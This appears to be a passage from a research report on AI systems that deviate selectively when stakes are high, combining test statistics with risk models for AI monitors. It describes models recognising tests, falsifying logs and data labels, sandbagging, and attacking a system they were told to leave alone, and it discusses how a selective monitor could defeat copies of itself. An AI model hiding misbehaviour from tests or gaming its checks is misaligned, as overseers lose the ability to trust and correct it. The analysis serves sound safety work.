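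According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish whether an agent would have gone further in different circumstances. Answering that question would come closest to showing how the agent's behaviour changes with the stakes, but the question was outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

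## How much can clean behaviour at low stakes show about high stakes?

Suppose a company gives its AI system 100,000 test tasks and sees no deviation. How much evidence this gives against selectivity depends on how many of the tests offered the system a large payoff, and on whether the system believed the offer.

### What zero failures can rule out

If a system deviates with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent, it gets through n tests without deviating with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

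(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 30 operations can rule out a death rate above about 10%, but can't rule out a rate of 5%.

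For 100,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.00003. But the rule needs independent tests with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out, and a selective system's probability of failure changes with the payoff. The bound therefore limits only its average failure rate over a mix of situations like the one in the tests.

In the company with a million tasks a year, one task in 10,000 was costly. A representative set of 100,000 tests would include about ten such tasks. If those are also the only ones with a large payoff, the bound for them is

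1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

The system could therefore deviate on 26% of the high-payoff tasks, which would lose the company about 26,000 units a year. If the rate were 0.00003 on every task, the loss would be about 33 units. The two bounds are consistent because only one task in 10,000 is high-payoff, so deviating on 26% of those tasks gives an overall rate of 0.000026. The company would need about 300 clean tests on high-payoff tasks to lower the bound for them to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

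OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, its monitor never gave the highest severity rating, which is reserved for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three puts the rate of such actions at no more than about one in 18,000 for similar tasks. But if only one in 10,000 of the tasks offered an opportunity worth misbehaving for, the sample contained about five of them, and the upper bound on the rate for those tasks is 45%.

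OpenAI also ran a test in which agents had more to gain from crossing a boundary. It gave them very hard hacking tasks and planted the answer in a nearby system that they weren't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

### Starting from a 10% suspicion

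A bound doesn't tell the company how likely it is that its system is selective. For that, the company needs a probability from before the tests, called a prior. Say it is 10%. Assume that an ordinary system never deviates in the tests, and that a selective one deviates only if the payoff is large and it both takes the opportunity as real and acts on it, which happens with probability a in each test. After n clean high-payoff tests,

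P(selective) = 0.1(1 − a)ⁿ / (0.1(1 − a)ⁿ + 0.9).

| Clean tests | Chance that a selective system deviates in each | Chance that it passes them all | Probability that the system is selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 with a low payoff | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 with a high payoff | 30% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 with a high payoff | 2% | 82% | 8% |

The company learns nothing about selectivity from the low-payoff tests, because both kinds of system pass them. Random faults would change this very little if both kinds had them equally often. Passing ten high-payoff tests is strong evidence against selectivity if a selective system would have a 30% chance of failing each one. If that chance were 2%, the company would need about 177 tests to learn as much.

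Even a 0.3% chance that a system is selective may be too high. If a selective system would deviate on all 100 high-stakes tasks, losing 100,000 units a year, that chance adds about 300 units to the expected loss. The 100 random deviations in the original example caused a loss of only 110. An 8% chance adds about 8,000.

The 10% prior is open to dispute. Someone who started at 50% would end at 2.7% with the convincing tests but at 45% with the unconvincing ones, so unconvincing tests leave people roughly where they began. Using a prior meant to express ignorance doesn't help either, because two standard ones give different expected deviation rates after ten clean tests, 8.3% and 4.5%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer a prior that uses all the available information. They also warn that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire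 when someone uses it in a later decision.

### One cue that gives every test away

The calculation multiplies 0.7 by itself ten times, which is valid only if the system judges each test separately. Suppose instead that all ten tests use the same invented company, which the system has a 30% chance of finding believable. The system then treats either all ten opportunities as real or none of them. A selective system passes the whole set with probability 0.7, so the testers' suspicion that the system is selective falls only to 7.2%, the same as after one test. More tests with the same invented company wouldn't lower it further.

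Such cues are hard to remove. Hobbhahn discusses his work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. He describes a scenario that told an OpenAI o4-mini model about its successor. The model wouldn't believe that o4 or o5 existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so the team rebuilt the scenario around what the model already believed. Models can also be wrong about the date, so a test with the correct date may look fake to them.

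Ten tests from ten teams, with different settings and tools, are therefore probably worth more than 1,000 variations on one scenario.

### How well do models recognise tests?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability directly by showing 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking questions designed to reveal which was which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

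Every model judged records written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than records written by other models, so the mix of models that wrote the records can change which model scores as most aware. Asking about tests may also lead a model to consider a possibility it otherwise would not have, and Li and colleagues could not check whether the models answered honestly.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) had already objected to calling this kind of result "awareness". A program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't detect whether its own computer is indoors. The objection is fair, since a model that can classify someone else's conversation may never classify its own. Li and colleagues accept this and treat their score as an upper bound on what a model would detect unprompted.

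Other researchers count how often models raise the question themselves in their written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run for OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model's general abilities and came before any safety training. According to OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), the rise occurred on alignment tests, which check for misbehaviour, although the run did not train on them. On tests of ability, such reasoning stayed at zero.

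Measurements on newer models are mostly higher:

| Model | Setting | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in the run | Alignment tests | 2% |
| o3, late in the run | Alignment tests | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's 2026 tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's 2026 tests, same effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's 2026 tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
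| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

The settings differ too much for the rows to form one trend. Forkast, a news site, even reports that the rate in Apollo's tests fell from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI later said that Apollo did not have access to Sol's reasoning. But Anthropic also found significantly more of this reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

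A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Astra puts less incriminating material into its reasoning than Sol did, so its true rate of test awareness may well be higher than 41%. When 20% of runs mention a test, Hobbhahn asks how far anyone can trust the other 80%. Apollo concluded from its brief evaluation of Astra that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

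### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a clean result only if that awareness affects its behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI tested this by editing the model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they deleted passages about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such passages. Hobbhahn calls the effect statistically clear but partial, perhaps because the model remains aware of the test after the written passages are deleted.

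Anthropic got a similar result from the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, without relying on what the model writes. Some patterns in that activity had grown stronger during alignment training, and many of them were linked to fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn thinks questions about cause and effect remain, since suppressing a pattern may also disturb other things.

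Reasoning more about oversight doesn't necessarily reduce a model's misbehaviour in tests. During o3's training run, the model reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misbehaviour in one of the tests fluctuated and ended close to where it had started. A model that recognises a test still has to guess what the testers want, and some models guess wrong.

A model may even behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it rightly believed that nobody could get hurt, AISI's results would overstate the danger. AISI doesn't yet know how much this belief affected Astra's behaviour. It notes that models in earlier incidents had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting outside their limits.

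Later training can make the evidence harder to interpret. In one test, the o3 model had to record values that broke a limit, but could falsify the log instead. Between the end of the experimental run and the release of o3, falsification and other misbehaviour fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%. Reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its bad reasons.

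### Can a clean result ever count against the hypothesis?

Someone who believes that AI systems deviate selectively can explain away any clean result. They can say that the system had no reason to deviate if the payoff was small, and that it recognised the test or was waiting for a better chance if the payoff was large. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint of this kind against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that a theory is in effect unfalsifiable if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and none that anyone can test on earlier systems.

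Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers noted down their animals' most impressive signs without deciding what would count as failure. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the chimpanzee without knowing it. Nim's famous sentence of 16 signs was a string of requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has a similar weakness, because it has no clear theory of what would count as evidence. In one study, an unexpected chess move could count as an attempt to cheat, although a bad player also makes unexpected moves. They say the methods so far can't support strong conclusions for or against scheming, but they don't claim that it is unlikely in future models.

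The sceptics are right that explaining away every clean test provides no evidence for the suspicion. In the Bayesian calculation, a believer who says that a selective system would recognise every test sets a to zero. Clean tests then leave the suspicion at 10%, and the believer still has to justify that figure on other grounds.

The believer also has to choose *a* before seeing the results. Someone who set *a* at 30% and switches to 2% after ten clean tests is cheating. A person who is honestly unsure could give each value half the weight in advance. Ten clean tests then lower the suspicion from 10% to 4.5%, and about 97% of what remains is suspicion of the system that rarely falls for tests. Clean results are therefore evidence against selectivity, but mostly against the kind that is easiest to catch.

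### What would count against it

A believer in selectivity can name observations in advance that would lower the suspicion:

1. Models that are poor at recognising tests ignore large payoffs. If selectivity is common, testers should catch it first in weaker models. This is a prediction about earlier systems, which is what Barnett and colleagues ask for, and most models in the incentive experiments did deviate more when they had something to gain.
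2. Models in real use pass up large, natural opportunities, as shown by logs that someone checks afterwards. OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, so real opportunities seem much less likely than staged ones to arouse suspicion.
3. Suppressing a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness doesn't make it behave worse, while its other abilities stay intact. The result from Sonnet 4.5 went the other way.
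4. Deviation falls as the harm rises. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would cause harm, it falsified none in 20,000, where the earlier rate would have given about 34. Astra may have recognised this test as well.
5. A search of the model's internal activity finds no hidden aim, using a method that has found such aims in models where researchers planted them.

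The last observation could be especially valuable, because it doesn't depend on the model taking a staged opportunity. Li and colleagues cite work that used simple detectors to read evaluation awareness from the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, so some relevant states are readable. Reading an aim may be harder. Suppose a method finds 80% of planted aims and raises a false alarm in 10% of ordinary models. If it detects aims in selective systems at the same rate, it will find nothing in 20% of them and in 90% of ordinary ones, so finding nothing lowers a 10% suspicion that a model is selective to 2.4%. But an aim that researchers recently planted may be easier to find than one that grew over months of training. If the method would find only 30% of those, the same result lowers the suspicion only to 8%.

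## How can a risk model represent a component that may be choosing?

Suppose a company has finished its tests and still thinks there is a 1% chance that its monitoring model chooses when to fail. The company's event tree has a single branch for the monitor's failure. The analyst could give that branch a failure rate measured at high stakes, or split it into accidental and deliberate failure. The analyst could instead assume that the monitor will fail and check whether the other safeguards are enough, or compare safety plans using a range of probabilities in place of the 1%.

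### A separate rate for high stakes

The smallest change is to keep one failure probability on the branch but measure it where the stakes are high. The NRC's tables for plant operators already give separate error rates for routine work and extreme accidents.

This is enough for random faults, such as the railway model missing obstacles in fog. For a component with an aim, the analyst needs tests that offer a large gain and that the component believes are real. In the earlier example, ten such tests without a failure left an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. The accident frequency in the two-step tree could therefore be as high as 0.0026 a year, 260 times the figure from the test bench.

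Even a correct failure rate can mislead an analyst who multiplies it. Suppose the monitor fails in 1.1% of real emergencies on average. It might fail occasionally, or there might be a large chance that it is reliable and a small chance that it always fails. Both possibilities give the same accident frequency for one monitor, but very different frequencies for two.

### An accidental mode and a deliberate mode

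Let s now be the probability that the monitor is selective, and suppose that a selective monitor always withholds protection in a real emergency. The earlier formula for the two-step tree still applies, so s = 0.01 gives 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.00011 accidents a year, eleven times the figure for random failures.

There is a 99% chance that the monitor's true figure is 0.00001 accidents a year and a 1% chance that it is 0.01. The average is about 0.00011, which isn't the true figure in either case. The difference matters if 100 companies use the same model. Together they can expect an average of 0.011 accidents a year, or one in 91 years. But if the model isn't selective, they will have about one accident in 1,000 years. If it is, they will have about one every year, which could bankrupt an insurer who had planned for one in 91 years.

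The monitor's total probability of failing in an emergency is 0.01099, and the deliberate mode accounts for 0.01 of that. So after one failure in a real emergency, the companies should raise their suspicion of deliberate failure from 1% to 91%. If investigators assumed a random fault and installed a fresh copy of the same model, that copy would probably fail in the next emergency too.

### Why a second copy hardly helps

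Engineers often improve an unreliable safeguard by adding another. Suppose the company does this, so that an accident now requires both safeguards to fail. If the second one is another copy of the same model, both copies are selective or neither is, and the frequency becomes

0.01 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001²) = 0.00010.

The second copy has reduced accidents by only 9%. Other safeguards do much better:

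| Second safeguard | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00011 |
| Another copy of the same model | 0.00010 |
| A different model, with a 30% chance of being selective if the first is | 0.00003 |
| A different model, selective or not regardless of the first | 0.0000012 |
| A fixed rule with no aim | 0.00000011 |

Each model in the table has a 1% chance of being selective, and every safeguard has a random failure rate of 0.001. Random faults are assumed to be independent, which makes the copies look safer than they are, since two copies of a model tend to fail on the same inputs.

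An analyst who gave each copy a failure rate of 0.011 and multiplied the two rates would get 0.0000012 accidents a year, which is too low by a factor of about 80. When both copies fail together, it is a common-cause failure whose cause is a shared aim rather than a physical condition such as smoke or dirty water.

The fixed rule might be a short program that rejects any command to delete more than 100 records. It is far less sophisticated than a second model and will block some legitimate work, but it has no goal that letting a bad command through could serve. Its figure in the table holds only if the monitor can't switch the rule off or wait until someone else has.

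To split the failure into two modes, the analyst has to estimate how likely the component is to be selective, how reliably a selective one would act, and how far other components share its disposition. The initiating event may also need a deliberate mode, since a selective component might cause the emergency itself. If it could cause one emergency a year, the accident frequency with a single safeguard would be about 0.01 a year instead of 0.00011.

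### How nuclear plants plan for saboteurs

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study left sabotage out of its risk figures. Nuclear plants assess sabotage in a separate analysis that can largely do without a probability of attack.

IAEA guidance on sabotage begins with a national assessment of who might attack a nuclear plant and what they could do. The government can use this assessment to set a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand. The plant's operator and the regulator then work out a set of credible attacks, including some by insiders. The designers check whether the plant could detect, delay and stop each attack, which they can do without knowing how often it would happen.

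They also have to decide which parts of the plant to guard, using a method called *vital area identification*. Researchers developed it in the late 1970s and applied it to every US nuclear power plant, according to Varnado's *Vital Area Identification for Nuclear Facilities*. The method borrows heavily from accident analysis. Williams, Clark and colleagues (2023) explain in *Toward a New Approach for Vital Area Identification for Cutting-Edge Nuclear Facilities* that sabotage and accidents lead to the same kinds of radioactive release, so analysts can adapt their existing event trees and fault trees.

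Sandia National Laboratories' *An Introduction to Vital Area Identification* (2005) describes how an analyst draws a fault tree of acts of sabotage, notes where a saboteur could carry out each act, and inverts the tree to find which places the plant must protect.

Suppose that a release requires the loss of two pumps, in rooms 1 and 2, or of the power supply for both, in room 3. A saboteur succeeds by reaching

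(room 1 and room 2) or room 3.

The guards stop him by holding

(room 1 or room 2) and room 3.

The plant therefore has to guard the power supply and either one of the pumps. This answer doesn't depend on how likely an attack is.

A company could analyse an AI agent's permissions in the same way. Suppose the agent could leak customer records if it could both read the database and open an outside connection, or if it had the administrator's password. To prevent a leak, the company must withhold the password and either database access or outside connections, but it doesn't have to know whether the agent has an aim.

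Methods borrowed from accident analysis can miss sabotage. If three safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, independent faults would make all three fail together once in a billion demands. An analyst may therefore leave that sequence out, although a saboteur with keys to the rooms that house the safeguards could cause it in one night. The method also finds only the attacks that lead to the outcome at the top of the tree. At the Surry plant in Virginia, saboteurs damaged fresh fuel, which the rules did not require the plant to keep in a vital area.

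The greatest worry within a nuclear plant is an insider. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) describes three zones at US plants: an outer buffer, a protected area open only to some employees and to monitored visitors, and the vital area. If there is a credible threat to the site, nobody may be in a vital area alone. This two-person rule helps because two employees are unlikely both to be saboteurs, but pairing an AI model with a copy of itself gives no such assurance.

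### Assuming that the component will deviate

The company could treat its monitor as a nuclear plant treats a possible insider. The analyst sets the monitor's probability of failure to 1 and checks whether the remaining safeguards are enough. The accident frequency is then 0.01 a year times the probability that those safeguards all fail. If the company will accept one accident in a million years, the safeguards may all fail together at most once in 10,000 emergencies. Two independent fixed rules that each fail once in 1,000 emergencies would meet that limit, but one alone would not.

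Other industries use this kind of reasoning for their worst outcomes. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all use probabilities for the broad range of risks and deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. Such a guarantee means showing that a system meets precise criteria in precise scenarios. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but they note that developers can't give strong guarantees about current models, because the models' inner workings come from training and aren't specified by hand. A short program that checks a model's commands is easier to guarantee, so the company should probably rely on safeguards of that kind.

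The analyst no longer has to estimate s, but must describe what a hostile component could do, which amounts to a design basis threat for the model. The developer can test the model's abilities, but a selective model might hide some of them, and next year's model will probably have more. The description therefore needs a generous margin and frequent revision. Keeping the safeguards secret is also a problem. The IAEA guidance covers how to protect the documents that identify a plant's vital areas, but an AI agent may be able to read the company's list of safeguards while doing its work.

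Assuming the worst everywhere would also be very expensive. A company that treated its parking-fine software as a potential saboteur would waste money it needed for its servers. Nuclear regulators face the same problem, and the IAEA recommends matching protection to the threat, the attractiveness of the target and the possible consequences. Attractiveness is roughly what the component would gain, and consequences are the stakes, so a company could assume hostility only in tasks where both are high.

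Sometimes the remaining safeguards won't be good enough, however much the company spends. The company must then either give up the use or ask how likely the monitor is to be selective after all.

### Comparing plans over a range

The analyst may be able to give a range for s even if no single figure is defensible. Suppose the company's advisers think s is somewhere between 0 and 10%, and an accident would cost $100 million. A second copy of the monitor costs $500 a year to run. A fixed rule costs $5,000 a year, mostly in delayed work. These are the total expected costs per year, including accidents:

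| Plan | s = 0 | s = 1% | s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | $1,000 | $11,000 | $100,900 |
| Monitor and second copy | $500 | $10,500 | $100,500 |
| Monitor and fixed rule | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,100 |

The fixed rule has by far the best worst case. Brown and Cox's defender used the same reasoning to divide protection between two targets. The worst case is easy to find here because the cost rises steadily with s, so the analyst only has to check the top of the range. In larger models it can be hard to find, and Murray and colleagues note that methods using ranges of probability can require a great deal of computing.

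The table also shows that the company can choose between the plans without knowing s precisely. The second copy is cheaper if s is below about 0.45%, and the fixed rule is cheaper if s is above that. Advisers who disagree about whether s is 2% or 10% can still agree on the fixed rule.

This method fails if the range is arbitrary. With an upper limit of 0.1%, the second copy would have the better worst case, at about $1,500 compared with $5,000. With an upper limit of 100%, the method is the same as assuming that the monitor will deviate. Someone who prefers a particular plan can therefore get it by choosing the range, so the company should fix the range before anyone calculates the costs. The method also compares only worst cases, so if the monitor is harmless, the fixed rule wastes $4,500 a year.

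### What current AI risk models leave out

Murray and colleagues model cyberattack risk by estimating the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage. Experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity, and a computer samples from those ranges many times to find the spread of possible losses. Each step's probability is conditional on the success of earlier steps, as it should be in an event tree.

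The method does not account for better odds attracting more attackers, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose ten groups each attack once a year with a 10% chance of success, so on average one attack succeeds each year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the method gives two successful attacks. But if the better odds also attract ten more groups, the average will be four. The method also avoids steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. This keeps the calculation manageable but makes it harder to represent an attacker who changes plan.

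A modeller could extend the diagram to cover a component's disposition. If several steps share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, the modeller can add that cause to the diagram and connect it to each step. The modeller could add "the monitor is selective" in the same way, connecting it to every safeguard that uses the same model as the monitor and to that model's test results.

Murray and colleagues come close to this in their plans for future work. Models sometimes underperform in tests, either because the testers didn't draw out their abilities or because the models did badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Every risk estimate based on those tests would then be too low. Suppose a company bases ten risk estimates on one model's test scores, and there is a 5% chance that the model underperformed. The chance that all ten estimates are too low is then 5%. If the errors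 were independent, with a 5% chance each, all ten would occur together about once in ten trillion cases. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of underperformance "would dominate any other parameter" if they included it.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating accidental from deliberate failures in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They argue that the usual failure-rate calculations are insufficient for a system that can discover and exploit new ways to fail. They distinguish incompetence-based hazards, in which a system fails at something we want, from competence-based hazards, in which it succeeds at something we don't want. Ordinary tests measure the first kind fairly well, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect the second kind to cause greater harm and be harder to assess.

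Their distinction isn't quite the same as the two modes. A model that skilfully helps a criminal because he asked for help is a competence-based hazard, but it may have no aim of its own. An analyst also couldn't infer from the distinction that failures of the second kind will be concentrated where the payoff is large. Their use of broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, does suit a quantity like s, because "between 0.1% and 1%" reflects the uncertainty better than 0.4% does.

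In a workshop paper that draws on a meeting of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". Their main reason is that abilities tend to improve together. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. If one model in ten can do each, independence implies that one in 100 can do both, but the true figure could be as high as one in ten.

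This dependence comes from the model's ability, not from choice. A capable model makes both steps easier whether or not it gains anything, so a risk model could handle correlated abilities perfectly and still leave out selectivity. Handling these correlations is already laborious, because five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45.

AI systems may also help produce the estimates. Because experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues experimented with using language models to simulate cybersecurity specialists. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimators have the same architecture as the systems they assess. The problem would be especially serious for s. If a company asked a copy of its monitor how likely the monitor was to be selective, a selective copy would have an incentive to give a low figure.

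### Is a guess worse than a blank?

Critics can object that the deliberate term is a guess, yet outweighs everything the engineers have measured. In the two-step tree, changing s from 0.1% to 10% raises the accident frequency about fifty-fold, from 0.00002 to 0.001 a year. Someone could adjust s to get the answer they wanted, and years of careful testing would hardly affect the result. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that modelling dependencies of any kind can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling them.

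But an analyst who leaves out the deliberate term sets s to zero, which is also a guess, and a very confident one. The term would raise the random figure by less than a tenth only if s were below one in 10,000. The most convincing tests in the earlier example lowered s from 10% to 0.3%, which is thirty times that limit.

Nuclear analysts can leave sabotage out of an accident tree because other people at the plant plan for it separately, using a design basis threat, which describes the attackers the plant must be able to defend against. If an AI company leaves deliberate failure out of its risk model, there may be nobody else at the company planning for it.

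The objection is a good reason not to publish 0.00011 as if someone had measured it. The analyst can instead report two figures, 0.00001 a year from random faults and 0.01 × s from deliberate failure, along with the value of s at which the company's decision would change. Readers can then see which part comes from measurement, and engineers can still see whether their work has reduced random faults.

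The importance of the missing term depends on what the company is deciding. Jackson and colleagues point out that a lower bound on risk may be enough for choosing which problem to fix first, but that a limit on acceptable risk may require an upper bound. The figure of 0.00001 is a lower bound if the monitor might be selective. The company could use it to choose between two brands of server, but not to show that accidents will happen less than once in 50,000 years. An accident rate that low would require s to be below about 0.1%.
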